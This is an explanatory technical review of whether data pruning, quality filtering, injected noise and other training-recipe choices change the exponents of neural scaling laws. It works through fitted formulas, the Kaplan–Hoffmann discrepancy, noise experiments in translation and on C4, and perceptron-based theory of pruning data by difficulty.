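# Can data pruning, quality filtering and other recipe choices change scaling exponents?

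## What a scaling exponent is and what it means to change one

A neural scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a machine-learning model's performance from the resources used to train it: the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the amount of training data, and compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Language models train on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Researchers usually measure their performance by the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each next token, averaged over a text. The loss is expressed in nats, and lower is better.

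Over wide ranges, a language model's loss falls roughly as a power of each resource (model size, data and compute). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) reported power laws of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, some of them across more than seven orders of magnitude. Developers now use such laws to decide how big a model to train and on how much text. The power is called the scaling exponent, and it sets how fast the loss falls as the resource grows. A better training recipe (every choice in a run other than its size, such as data selection, optimizer and numerical precision) can clearly lower the loss curve. Whether it can also change the exponent, and so the curve's slope on log-log axes, is much less settled, partly because a change in slope and a shift are hard to tell apart in real measurements.

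### The formula and the compute exponent

The formula that most researchers now fit comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L(N, D) = E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

L is the loss after training, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss floor, which scaling cannot remove. For text, it should correspond to the entropy of the language itself, the unpredictability that would remain for an ideal model. A·N^(−α) is the loss added by having a finite model, and B·D^(−β) is the loss added by taking a finite number of training steps on a finite sample. Fitting the formula to a set of training runs gives the values of E, the coefficients A and B, and the exponents α and β. The formula describes runs that use each token about once.

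Subtracting the floor from the loss leaves the reducible loss. If the model is so large that the penalty for its finite size is negligible, the reducible loss is B·D^(−β). Plotted against D on logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with slope −β, and B affects only the line's height.

The exponent for compute follows from the other two. Training costs about six FLOPs per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND, and on a fixed budget a larger model means fewer tokens. To find the best split, put D = C/(6N) into the formula, differentiate with respect to N and set the result to zero. This gives

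α·A·N^(−α) = β·B·D^(−β)

so at the optimum the two penalties stand in a fixed ratio, whatever the budget. Solving for N and D gives N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β)). Put either of these back into its own term and the same power comes out: the reducible loss falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). The compute exponent is therefore αβ/(α+β).

The compute exponent is smaller than both α and β, because its reciprocal is 1/α + 1/β. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) fitted α = β = 0.353 to runs on C4, a cleaned collection of web text, which gives a compute exponent of about 0.18. If a better dataset changed only the data term, the compute exponent would stay below α however large β became. With α at 0.35, doubling β from 0.35 to 0.70 raises the compute exponent only from 0.175 to 0.233.

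### Four ways for a recipe to be better

A new recipe can lower a coefficient, raise an exponent, lower the loss floor, or make each token or parameter count for more. All four changes reduce the loss of a given run, but their effects differ at the next scale up.

With exponents this small, lowering the loss takes much more data. Halving a power-law term takes 2^(1/β) times the data, which is 1,024 times at β = 0.1 and 32 times at β = 0.2. For the same reason, a small cut in the coefficient B greatly reduces the data needed to reach a given loss. At β = 0.1, lowering B by 10% reduces the data needed by a factor of 2.9 at every scale.

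The table compares the four for a hypothetical, very large model with β = 0.2 and a data term of 1 nat at 1 billion tokens. It shows how many times more data the old recipe would need to match each new one.

| Change in the recipe | At 1 billion tokens | At 100 billion | At 10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient B cut by 10% | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Each token worth 1.5 old tokens | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
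| Exponent β raised from 0.20 to 0.22 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Floor E lowered by 0.05 nats | 1.3 | 2.0 | 6.7 |

The larger exponent gives no advantage at 1 billion tokens because the example sets the two curves to cross there. Below that point, the recipe with the larger exponent has the higher loss, so a researcher who compared the two only on small runs would reject the recipe that is better for large ones. The same arithmetic applies to compute. A lower coefficient gives a fixed compute multiplier (how many times more compute the old recipe needs to reach the same loss), while a larger exponent gives a multiplier that grows with scale.

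Lowering the floor E also makes the multiplier grow, and more dramatically, even though the slope of the reducible loss stays the same. In this example, once the new recipe is trained on more than about 3 quadrillion tokens, the old recipe cannot match its loss with any amount of data. The floor is the easiest constant to change by accident, because a filter that changes the validation text along with the training text can lower E if the new text is easier to predict.

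If a recipe change increases effective data so that each token counts as k tokens, the data term becomes B·(kD)^(−β), which is the old term with its coefficient multiplied by k^(−β). A constant k above 1 therefore lowers the coefficient and leaves the exponent unchanged. The exponent changes only if k grows as a power of D. If k grows as D^c, the exponent becomes β(1 + c). If k shrinks as the dataset grows, the advantage fades.

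### Why fitted exponents mislead

Researchers estimate a scaling exponent by finding the constants that best fit the losses of a few dozen runs. Over a short range of scales, quite different constants fit almost equally well.

Suppose the true law is L = 1.7 + D^(−0.3), where D is the amount of data in multiples of the smallest run. Both this law and L = 1.5 + 1.2·D^(−0.233) give 2.70 nats for the smallest run and 2.20 for a run ten times larger, and they differ by less than 0.01 in between. At 1,000 times the smallest run, the true law gives 1.83 and the other gives 1.74. Reaching 1.74 under the true law takes more than 40 times as much data, even though its exponent is steeper, because its floor is higher.

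Leaving the floor out altogether distorts the exponent more. On logarithmic axes, the slope of the total loss equals the true exponent multiplied by the reducible share of the loss. With a total loss of 2.2 and a floor of 1.7, an exponent of 0.3 therefore looks like 0.07. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports fits to six models of the public Pythia series, where the exponents with and without a floor differed by nearly a factor of two. In *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026), the researchers fixed the floor in advance, and moving it from 1.55 to 1.85 mainly rescaled the exponent for model size.

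*Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) measured how much curves that fit the same runs about equally well can disagree. The standard fitting method starts an optimizer from a grid of guesses and keeps only the best result, so the other curves go unreported. On synthetic runs, the paper found two curves with fitting errors within 1% of the best possible that, when extrapolated to 300 times the training range, differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute needed for a given loss. On four real sets of runs, curves that fitted at least as well as the standard method's result disagreed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of the disagreement on real runs comes from poor optimization, since the standard method's fitting errors were 2% to 180% above the lowest possible. The synthetic result shows that better optimization alone would not remove the ambiguity.

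The choice of runs can make this problem worse. If every run uses the same number of tokens per parameter, D is a fixed multiple of N, and both penalties become powers of a single variable. When α is close to β, the fit can hardly separate their effects. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) proves that such designs leave some combinations of the constants almost undetermined.

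The formula itself is also disputed. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) compared Hoffmann and colleagues' sum with a formula that couples the two penalties. The coupled formula extrapolated better in most tests, in one case with less than a tenth of the error, and slightly worse in one. β has a slightly different meaning in a coupled formula, so exponents from the two formulas are not directly comparable.

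An estimated exponent can depend heavily on the fitting step. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed part of Hoffmann and colleagues' data, fitted the same formula again and got substantially different constants. The published constants described the reconstructed runs poorly. The data exponent β went from 0.28 to 0.37 with no change to any recipe. Halving the data term takes about 12 times the data when β is 0.28 and 6.5 times when it is 0.37.

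### The Kaplan–Hoffmann discrepancy

Researchers have mostly settled the best-known disagreement over an exponent and traced its causes. It concerned the exponent a in N ∝ C^a, which describes how the best model size N grows with compute C. In the formula above, a equals β/(α+β), so it depends only on the ratio of the two loss exponents, and doubling both would leave it unchanged.

Kaplan and colleagues estimated the exponent *a* at 0.73 after adjusting for batch size, down from 0.88. By their estimate, ten times the compute calls for a model 5.5 times as large but only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and estimated *a* in three ways, getting 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. Their results imply that model size and data should grow about equally, each by roughly 3.2 times for ten times the compute.

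Hoffmann and colleagues tested the claim with a single large run. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, used the same compute as the older Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on nearly everything, including MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, where it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%. This settled which advice was better, but not why the two groups had found such different slopes. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the size of the training steps shrinks over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had not matched the schedule to each run's length.

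Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the old result and then corrected its setup one step at a time. They trained models with 5 million to 901 million parameters on two text datasets.

| Setup | a on OpenWebText2 | a on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close copy of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Compute of the last layer counted | 0.699 | 0.706 |
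| Warmup shortened for small models | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Optimizer settings tuned by model size, no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The schedule was a minor factor. Matching it changed a by only 0.03, and the final result agreed with Hoffmann and colleagues even with a constant learning rate. The factors that did matter all affected the smallest runs most. Omitting the last layer understated the compute by roughly 90% for the smallest models and 10% for the largest. The warmup, during which the learning rate gradually rises, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens regardless of model size, so small models needed extra data to get past it. The fixed batch size left the small runs with only a few hundred training steps.

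A change in the level of the loss can therefore be mistaken for a change in exponent. Shortening the warmup and tuning the optimizer each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats at low compute but did little at higher compute. Without these fixes, the loss starts higher and falls more steeply, so the badly tuned recipe appears to scale better. Anyone comparing two recipes by their exponents needs to check whether both had decent settings at low compute. The benefit of learning-rate decay, by contrast, grew with compute. Porian and colleagues thought decay might make the loss fall faster, but they did not test whether it changed the exponent.

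Their fit of loss against compute included a floor and had an exponent of about 0.1, twice that of Kaplan and colleagues, whose formula had no floor. Hoffmann and colleagues' balance between model size and data has held up since. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found three inconsistent sets of parameter counts for the original Chinchilla models, up to 15.2% apart, but the main results barely changed whichever set they used. Switching from Kaplan and colleagues' allocation to Hoffmann and colleagues' produced a multiplier that grows with scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates the saving at 1.75-fold for models the size of GPT-2, from 2019, and 4-fold for models the size of PaLM, from 2022.

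### The finding that better models do not learn on a steeper curve

The main evidence that recipes don't change exponents comes from an earlier Baidu paper, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). Hestness, Narang and colleagues studied translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They cut each dataset into nested subsets spanning two to three orders of magnitude in size, searched for the best model at each size, and plotted error against dataset size.

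Different architectures gave nearly parallel lines. For word-level language models, two very different recurrent network designs had the same exponent, 0.0656, to within about 1%. Doubling the depth of one of them made it about 1.5% less accurate but did not change the slope. For character-level models, switching the optimizer from plain gradient descent to Adam lowered the curve by about 5% and moved the exponent from 0.0936 to 0.0954. Two speech recognizers shared an exponent of 0.299. The task did change the slope. Halving the error takes about 39,000 times as much data with an exponent of 0.0656 and ten times as much with 0.299.

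Hestness and colleagues wrote that they had "yet to find factors that affect the power-law exponent", and suggested looking at how the data were handled, including filtering. Their result is strong for the factors they varied, but these were mostly the model and the optimizer, and they did not test transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) assigns different exponents to transformers and the older recurrent LSTM networks, which means the gain from switching to transformers depends on scale.

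*Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) defends a broader version of the 2017 conclusion, arguing that generic features of current language models fix the exponents at one third for data, one third for parameters, and hence one sixth for compute. In this account, the data exponent follows from the softmax function that turns a model's outputs into probabilities, and the parameter exponent follows from penalties that fall in inverse proportion to the network's width and to its depth. The parameter count N grows as width squared times depth, so if a network keeps its proportions as it grows, its width and depth both grow as N^(1/3) and the penalties fall as N^(−1/3). If so, better data and architecture would change only the coefficients.

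The main fits in their position paper fix the exponents in advance and adjust only the other parameters, which shows little more than that the values are compatible with the data. They acknowledge that the more common theory derives the exponent from the training data. In that theory, models learn the common features of text before the rare ones, and the power law in the features' frequencies produces a power law in the loss. If that theory is right, a recipe that changes which examples a model sees might change the exponent.

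### Four checks for a claimed change of exponent

1. Which quantity is on the horizontal axis? An exponent for tokens, one for parameters and one for compute are different numbers, and it also matters what the researchers held fixed. Hestness and colleagues got 0.36 and 0.30 for translation models of fixed size, in a fit with a constant term, and about 0.13 when the model grew with the data and the constant was absent. With selected data there is a further choice between counting the examples kept and counting the full pool they came from.

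2. How many orders of magnitude does the fit cover? Lines with exponents of 0.20 and 0.22 separate by less than 5% over a tenfold range and by about 15% over a thousandfold one. A difference of 5% is well within what a slightly wrong floor or a few poorly tuned small runs can produce.

3. What is the uncertainty, and does it include the floor? As *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains, an error in the exponent grows in the forecast with the logarithm of the distance from the pilot runs, and estimating the floor adds an error tied to the other two constants. Narrow intervals deserve suspicion. Hoffmann and colleagues' parametric fit gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for a, and Besiroglu and colleagues traced such implausible precision to an optimizer that stopped too early. For two recipes, the interval that counts is the one around the difference between their exponents.

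4. Did the fit predict larger runs? *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends holding out some budgets or checking a larger run afterwards. Porian and colleagues did so with one run at about 8 × 10^19 FLOPs, which fell on their predicted trend. The model card of Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* reports a harder test: a forecast registered in advance came within 0.2% of the final loss of a run with 300 times the compute. Even this does not pin down an exponent. If the floor makes up four fifths of the loss, an error of 0.2% in the total is 1% of the reducible part, and the Delphi runs are among the four sets on which Mlodozeniec and Frei found equally good fits that disagreed at least 14-fold about compute. To support a claim that a recipe changed the slope, the fits for both recipes have to predict held-out runs, and the gap between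 those runs has to widen as the fits say it will.

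## Noise added to translation and language data

Machine translation was a natural place to follow up Hestness and colleagues' suggestion about the handling of data. Its training data come largely from web pages that crawlers collect in two languages and programs match sentence by sentence, which produces many bad pairs. Neural systems also seemed sensitive to noise. In *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, Khayrallah (2018) added an equal amount of noisy crawled text to a clean training set. A neural system lost 9.9 points of BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, while an older statistical system gained 1.2. However, a comparison at one dataset size cannot show whether noise changes the scaling exponent.

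### Three comparisons in machine translation

Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, trained English-to-German models on 500,000 to 512 million sentence pairs. They produced 20 curves of ten dataset sizes each and fitted them with a formula that, slightly rearranged, reads

L(D) = B·(1/D + 1/D₀)^p

D is the number of sentence pairs in millions, B is the coefficient and p is the exponent. D₀ is the dataset size around which the model becomes the bottleneck. The loss falls as D^(−p) well below D₀ and levels off at B·D₀^(−p) well above it, so p describes only the data-limited part of the curve. Because p applies to the whole loss, with no floor subtracted, its values are not directly comparable with β in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula.

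In the first comparison, a single exponent, 0.285, fit three architectures with about 300 million parameters each: a standard transformer, a GPT-style transformer, and a hybrid that used an LSTM, an older type of network, on the output side.

For the second, the researchers filtered ParaCrawl, a public collection of crawled translations that held about 750 million pairs after light cleaning. One filter, Bicleaner, scores pairs with hand-written rules, a fluency model and a classifier that detects mutual translations; it left about 300 million pairs. The other, contrastive data selection, scores each pair with two translation models, one of which has had extra training on trusted data, and ranks the pairs by the difference between the two scores. The researchers kept the top half of this ranking.

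The third comparison instead added noise to clean data. The researchers replaced 10% of the characters with random ones, deleted 15% of the words, and shuffled 10% of the sentence pairs so that the two sides no longer matched. One training set had the noise in the source sentences and another in the target sentences. Later work calls this level of noise "moderate", but with 10% of characters wrong, about four in ten five-letter words contain an error.

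The table gives the fitted constants, with D₀ and the final loss worked out from them.

| Training data | B | D₀ (million pairs) | Loss with unlimited data | Shared p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.97 | 16 | 0.87 | 0.296 |
| Noise in source | 2.22 | 15 | 1.00 | 0.296 |
| Noise in target | 2.77 | 3 | 1.98 | 0.296 |
| ParaCrawl, unfiltered | 2.50 | 29 | 0.98 | 0.278 |
| ParaCrawl, contrastive selection | 2.24 | 19 | 0.99 | 0.278 |
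| ParaCrawl, Bicleaner | 2.13 | 16 | 0.99 | 0.278 |

### Why a constant data ratio means an unchanged exponent

Suppose two datasets have the same exponent and different coefficients B₁ and B₂. While data are the bottleneck, they give equal losses when B₁·D₁^(−p) = B₂·D₂^(−p), and so when

D₁/D₂ = (B₁/B₂)^(1/p)

Neither the loss nor the dataset size appears on the right-hand side, so the ratio is the same at every scale. Conversely, if a researcher measures the horizontal distance between two curves at several losses and always finds the same ratio, the curves have the same exponent, because shifting a line sideways on logarithmic axes does not change its slope.

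By this formula, matching clean data takes 1.5 times as much data when the source sentences are noisy and 3.2 times as much when the target sentences are noisy. Matching the Bicleaner selection takes 1.8 times as many pairs from unfiltered ParaCrawl. In the filtering comparison, the ratio also holds beyond the data-limited part of the curves, because all three level off at nearly the same loss.

That result is weaker evidence for filtering than it seems. Bicleaner kept one of every 2.5 raw pairs, but 1.8 raw pairs have the same effect as one kept pair. Filtering saves training compute, but these constants suggest that a developer with a small pool and spare compute would do better to train on everything. Bansal and colleagues similarly conclude that more unfiltered data can replace filtered data.

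### Where more data stops compensating

Adding more data cannot fully compensate for the artificial noise, because the noisy curves level off at a higher loss than the clean one. Using 1.5 times as much data offsets source noise only while data are the bottleneck. According to the fitted constants, training this model on about 27 million clean pairs gives a loss that no amount of source-noised data can match. About 1 million clean pairs are enough to do the same for target-noised data. Bansal and colleagues leave open whether a larger model would remove the difference.

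The target-noise results are also a weak test of whether the exponent changes. With D₀ at about 3 million pairs, most of the curve lies in the region where the model is the bottleneck, so only the two or three smallest datasets constrain p much. The published exponents for noise and filtering also come from joint fits, which force all the datasets in a comparison to share one value. A good joint fit shows that one exponent is enough to describe the points, but not that separately fitted exponents would agree.

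Bansal and colleagues found that loss varied by up to 2% between repeated runs, and they estimated by simulation that this variation gives a single exponent a standard deviation of 0.02. The difference between two independent exponents would then have a standard deviation of about 0.03, so a true difference of 0.05 could easily go undetected. If clean data had an exponent of 0.30 and noisy data 0.25, the number of noisy pairs needed to match each clean pair would grow 2.5-fold for every hundredfold increase in clean data. Tuning can change the exponent by a similar amount. Choosing the best dropout rate (the share of the network randomly switched off during training) for each dataset size moved it from 0.27 to 0.23.

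Replacing human translations with back-translations had a larger effect. In back-translation, a developer has a model translate real German sentences into English, then trains an English-to-German system on the artificial pairs. Bansal and colleagues did this with four translation models of different sizes and obtained an exponent of about 0.19, compared with 0.27 for human translations. When data is the limiting factor, halving the loss takes about 13 times as much data at an exponent of 0.27 and 38 times as much at 0.19. Larger back-translation models improved the other constants in the scaling law but didn't raise the exponent.

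Bansal and colleagues explain the contrast by distinguishing independent noise from dependent noise. Independent noise, such as a random wrong character, is unrelated to the sentence, and a learner with enough data can in principle average it out. Dependent noise is determined by the sentence. If the translating model always renders "cat" as "dog", more data will only repeat the mistake. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment compares just one example of dependent noise with a few of independent noise. The researchers write that they do not yet know whether the constant exponent would hold for very different kinds of noise.

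### A quality parameter in the scaling law

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, turned the idea of a fixed exchange rate between quality and quantity into a formula. They added a quality parameter Q to Hoffmann and colleagues' law:

L(N, D, Q) = E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)·Q^(−γ)

Q equals 1 for clean data and falls towards 0 as corruption increases, and γ sets how much that matters. In the experiments, Q is the share of samples left intact. For translation, the researchers replaced half the tokens in each of a chosen share of sentence pairs with blank padding. For language modelling on C4, they swapped half the tokens in each chosen document for random ones from the vocabulary. They added noise to between 0 and 50% of samples, so even the noisiest dataset, with Q = 0.5, had only about a quarter of its tokens corrupted.

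For each task, the experiments used three dataset sizes, seven noise levels and three random draws. The datasets ranged from 37 to 147 million tokens for translation and were about 0.1, 1 and 10 billion tokens for language modelling. Each task used a single model size, so the fit combines the model-size term and the loss floor into one constant. For language modelling, the fit gave β = 0.396, γ = 0.401 and a combined constant of 3.44 nats. For translation, γ was 0.173.

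To see what the law implies, take a corpus in which half the documents are noised, and ask how much of it matches a clean corpus of D tokens. Setting the two data terms equal gives

D_noisy = D·Q^(−γ/β) = D·0.5^(−1.01) ≈ 2.02·D

A billion clean tokens equal 2.02 billion noisy ones, and the ratio is the same at every scale because D^(−β) appears in both data terms with the same β and cancels. This follows from the assumption that noise multiplies the effective data by a function of Q alone, since a fixed multiplier cannot change an exponent. The law does not allow β to vary with Q, so fitting it cannot show that β is constant.

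The derivation by Subramanyam and colleagues implies that effective data scale as Q^(γ/β) in their fitted law. For language modelling that power is 1.01, so a half-noised corpus is worth about half a clean one, as if the noised documents had taught the model nothing. Subramanyam and colleagues instead conclude from γ < 1 that effective data shrink more slowly than quality, and contrast this with theories that put γ at 1 or 2. Those theories concern effective data, so their exponents should be compared with γ/β rather than γ.

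The paper lists all the individual losses, so the assumption can be checked against them. The table compares the average extra loss from half-noised data with the extra loss the fitted law gives.

| Extra loss at Q = 0.5, in nats | 0.1 billion tokens | 1 billion | 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 0.298 | 0.129 | 0.087 |
| Fitted law | 0.310 | 0.125 | 0.050 |

At 10 billion tokens, the noise raised the loss by 0.037 nats more than the law predicts, which is several times the spread between repeated runs. Interpolation along the clean curve shows that one billion half-noised tokens gave the same loss as about 0.5 billion clean ones, a ratio of 2.0, but 10 billion matched only about 3.5 billion, a ratio of 2.9. Half of those 10 billion tokens were in intact documents, so training on the noised documents as well gave a higher loss than leaving them out would have.

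A growing ratio could come from a smaller exponent or a higher floor. Separate fits for each noise level point to the floor. The merged constant rises from 3.41 nats for clean data to 3.50 for half-noised data, while β rises from 0.38 to 0.42, so the noisy curve is if anything slightly steeper. The small rise in β deserves little weight, because three dataset sizes determine the three constants exactly and leave no data to test the formula. But the pattern matches what Bansal and colleagues found for artificial noise in translation. The model had only about 100 million parameters, and its size may well have been the bottleneck at 10 billion tokens.

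The translation runs are less useful for estimating scaling exponents, because their dataset sizes span only a factor of four. For half-noised data, the second doubling lowered the loss by more than the first (0.33 nats against 0.30), which is impossible under a falling power law with a constant floor. Padding did less harm than random swaps. Half-noised data beat half as much clean data at both sizes that allow the comparison, so the model still learned something from the noised pairs.

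As an out-of-sample test, Subramanyam and colleagues measured the language models' loss on unseen text and refitted the law. They got β = 0.391 and γ = 0.337, close to the first values, with a merged constant of 4.54 nats. The law therefore also describes losses on other text. But they re-estimated the constants instead of predicting the new losses in advance, and they used the same runs, so the test gives no new evidence about larger scales.

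Testing one model size is also not enough to support the authors' suggestion that γ is a property of the task. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that the rise in a model's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) on clean text is approximately a power law in the share of corrupted training tokens. The exponent depends on both model size and training time.

### Injected noise and the faults of web text

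Some web text looks like random tokens because of decoding errors, defences against crawlers and abandoned sites. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) imitated this gibberish by adding sequences of random tokens to the training data of GPT-2-sized models. The loss on clean text rose by 0.2% with 5% noise and by about 1% with 20% noise. They argue that gibberish does little harm because it never overlaps with real text, so a model can fit the two separately. This separation is not possible when the corruption is inside otherwise readable documents, as in the C4 experiment.

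Most bad web text is unlike randomly swapped tokens. *Dolma* (2024), which documents an open training corpus, describes page headers left over from HTML conversion, boilerplate and short fragments. The grading instructions in *ReScraper* (2026), on cleaning web pages, list spam, navigation menus, cookie notices, product listings and auto-generated text. Such text is often highly predictable, so a model will use capacity to learn it, whereas it can learn almost nothing from random tokens except how often each occurs. Random swaps also don't imitate redundancy. Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Language Models*, name dense, repetitive data as a main reason gains slow at scale.

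Subramanyam and colleagues defend their noise as a stand-in for real degradation by showing that a reference model's embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning) move steadily further from the original as noise increases. This shows that more noise destroys more meaning, but not that a document with scrambled words affects training the same way as a menu or a spam page. The ParaCrawl comparison is better evidence because its filters removed real faults, though some of these, such as misalignment, are specific to translated pairs. For filtered web text in language modelling, *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Ardalani, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result, and other experiments have injected junk text at much higher compute.

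All the noise experiments in translation and on C4 also kept the noise rate the same at every dataset size, but the rate rises when a developer enlarges a corpus by accepting worse and worse pages. The theory in *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law* (2025) predicts that improvement slows if the corrupted share grows as the square root of the dataset size, and stalls if it grows in proportion to the dataset size. The measured slope would then be shallower, even though no fixed noise rate changed the exponent.

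## Pruning image datasets by difficulty

Declining quality makes the measured slope shallower as a corpus grows, but selection could make it steeper. A developer with a larger pool can choose more strictly, so the average training example might become more useful as the dataset grows. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues based the best-known claim of a changed exponent on this idea in *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022). They studied data pruning, in which a developer ranks the examples in a pool by a score and trains on only part of the ranking. In their theory of a very simple learner, error falls exponentially with the number of examples kept. Each halving of the error therefore requires adding a fixed number of examples, rather than multiplying the number of examples by a fixed factor as under a power law. They then tested whether image classifiers behave the same way.

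### The teacher-student perceptron

The theory concerns the perceptron, a classifier with a single layer of weights. It multiplies each of N input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and assigns one of two classes according to the sign of the sum. The weights define a flat boundary through the space of inputs, with one class on each side. In the teacher-student setup, the inputs are random Gaussian vectors, and a fixed perceptron called the teacher gives each one its correct label. A second perceptron, the student, has to recover the teacher's weights from these labelled examples. The student's test error is the angle between its weights and the teacher's divided by 180°, so a student at 18° misclassifies 10% of new examples.

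Sorscher and colleagues prune a pool of P examples in four steps:

1. Train a perceptron, the probe, on the pool for a few epochs (passes through the data).
2. Compute the margin of each example, J·(yx), where J is the probe's weight vector, x the input and y its label, +1 or −1.
3. Keep the fraction f of the pool with the smallest margins, which leaves D = fP examples.
4. Train a new student to completion on those D examples.

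The margin measures how far an example lies on the correct side of the probe's boundary, so a smaller margin means a harder example. This kind of pruning keeps the hard examples.

For the calculation, the researchers replace the trained probe with a random one at a chosen angle to the teacher. They use the replica method, a technique from statistical physics for averaging over random datasets, to derive equations for the student's error. The equations become exact as N and P grow together, and they closely match simulations with 200 weights. The first results assume an angle of zero, so the probe is identical to the teacher.

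### What the theory predicts

One prediction is that whether to keep the hardest or easiest examples depends on how many examples the pool holds per weight. When it holds many, keeping the hardest gives a much lower error than keeping the same number at random. When it holds few, keeping the hardest is worse than random, and keeping the easiest is the better choice. Sorscher and colleagues explain that easy examples show the rough position of the boundary and hard ones show its details, so a student without enough data to find the rough position overfits to the details. *Hard Way, The Only Way* (2026) has since proved a version of this switch from hardest to easiest.

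The other two predictions concern the slope. Without pruning, the error falls as 1/D, a power law with an exponent of 1. If the developer keeps a fixed fraction f as the pool grows, the error falls exponentially at first and then as 1/D. The exponential decline continues only if f shrinks as the pool grows. If the developer uses the best combination of pool size and f for each number of kept examples, the error falls at least exponentially.

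A rough calculation shows why. The student's error ε is the probability that student and teacher disagree about a new example. An example is mainly useful when it falls in this region of disagreement, and each useful example removes a roughly constant share of the remaining error. With random selection, the share of useful examples is ε itself. If d = D/N is the number of kept examples per weight and c is a constant, then

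dε/dd ≈ −c·ε·ε, which gives ε ≈ 1/(c·d)

The region of disagreement lies close to the teacher's boundary. Keeping only the fraction f nearest to that boundary raises the useful share from ε to about ε/f, up to a maximum near 1. As long as ε is larger than f, almost every kept example is useful, so

dε/dd ≈ −c·ε, which gives exponential decay

Once the error ε has fallen below f, the useful share is ε/f and the error again falls as 1/D. To keep the decline exponential, the developer has to lower f in step with ε.

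Sorscher and colleagues describe the same mechanism in terms of information. The information gained from each further example shrinks towards zero with random selection but approaches 1 nat with ever stricter pruning. A label with two possible values can convey at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so the rest comes from the score. A perfect score selects examples by their distance from the teacher's boundary, so the selection already depends on the boundary the student has to learn. The researchers attribute the faster-than-exponential part of the decline to information from the probe. They also calculate that a student could recover the teacher perfectly from any number of examples if all had exactly the right margin, but they note that this has no practical use because finding such examples takes an infinite pool.

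### What an imperfect score does

A probe at zero angle to the teacher is already a perfect classifier, so a more realistic calculation sets the probe at an angle. The error then falls exponentially at first and later as a power law. At 10°, pruning a large pool to less than 24% of its size brings no further gain, and at 20° the limit is 46%.

The limit arises because the kept examples cluster around the probe's boundary rather than the teacher's. Stricter pruning brings them closer to the probe's boundary, but as f approaches zero, their average squared distance from the teacher's boundary levels off at sin²θ, where θ is the angle between the two boundaries. The region where the student and teacher disagree keeps narrowing, so a falling share of the kept examples lands in it.

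Probes at 10° and 20° misclassify 5.6% and 11% of examples. The smallest useful fraction is a little over four times the probe's error rate at both angles, and the theory predicts that the two are proportional at small angles. Pruning a pool to 1% without going below the smallest useful fraction would take a probe with an error of about 0.23%. The exponential phase requires f to fall along with the student's error, so the probe must be at least about as accurate as the student it helps to train. A developer who had such a probe could use it as the classifier instead of training a student.

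An imperfect probe still helps. Past the crossover, at the smallest useful fraction f, each kept example is worth roughly 1/f randomly chosen ones, or about four at 10° and two at 20°. Because this gain in effective data is a constant factor, the exponent stays at 1.

### Tests on image classifiers

Sorscher and colleagues tested the predictions by training ResNets, a common type of image network, on three standard datasets: CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and ImageNet (about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes). Real images have no teacher to measure a margin against, so they used other scores of difficulty. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN they used EL2N, the size of a network's error on an image early in training, averaged over ten probe networks. For ImageNet they used memorization, which measures how much more likely a network is to label an image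 correctly when that image is in its training set.

The switch between easy and hard examples appeared on CIFAR-10 much as the theory predicts. On all three datasets, the researchers report that error followed power laws like those of random selection when they kept a fixed fraction of the data, but that the lowest error for each number of examples kept fell faster than a power law. The effect was weaker on ImageNet when they replaced memorization with EL2N or with a score that needs no labels.

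The probe's quality also mattered as predicted. When the researchers scored SVHN with probes trained for 4 epochs, a power law bounded the best error from below. With probes trained for 40 epochs, the error dropped below that power law. Of all the experiments, this one most closely matches the theory's account of when the power law returns, because only the quality of the score changed.

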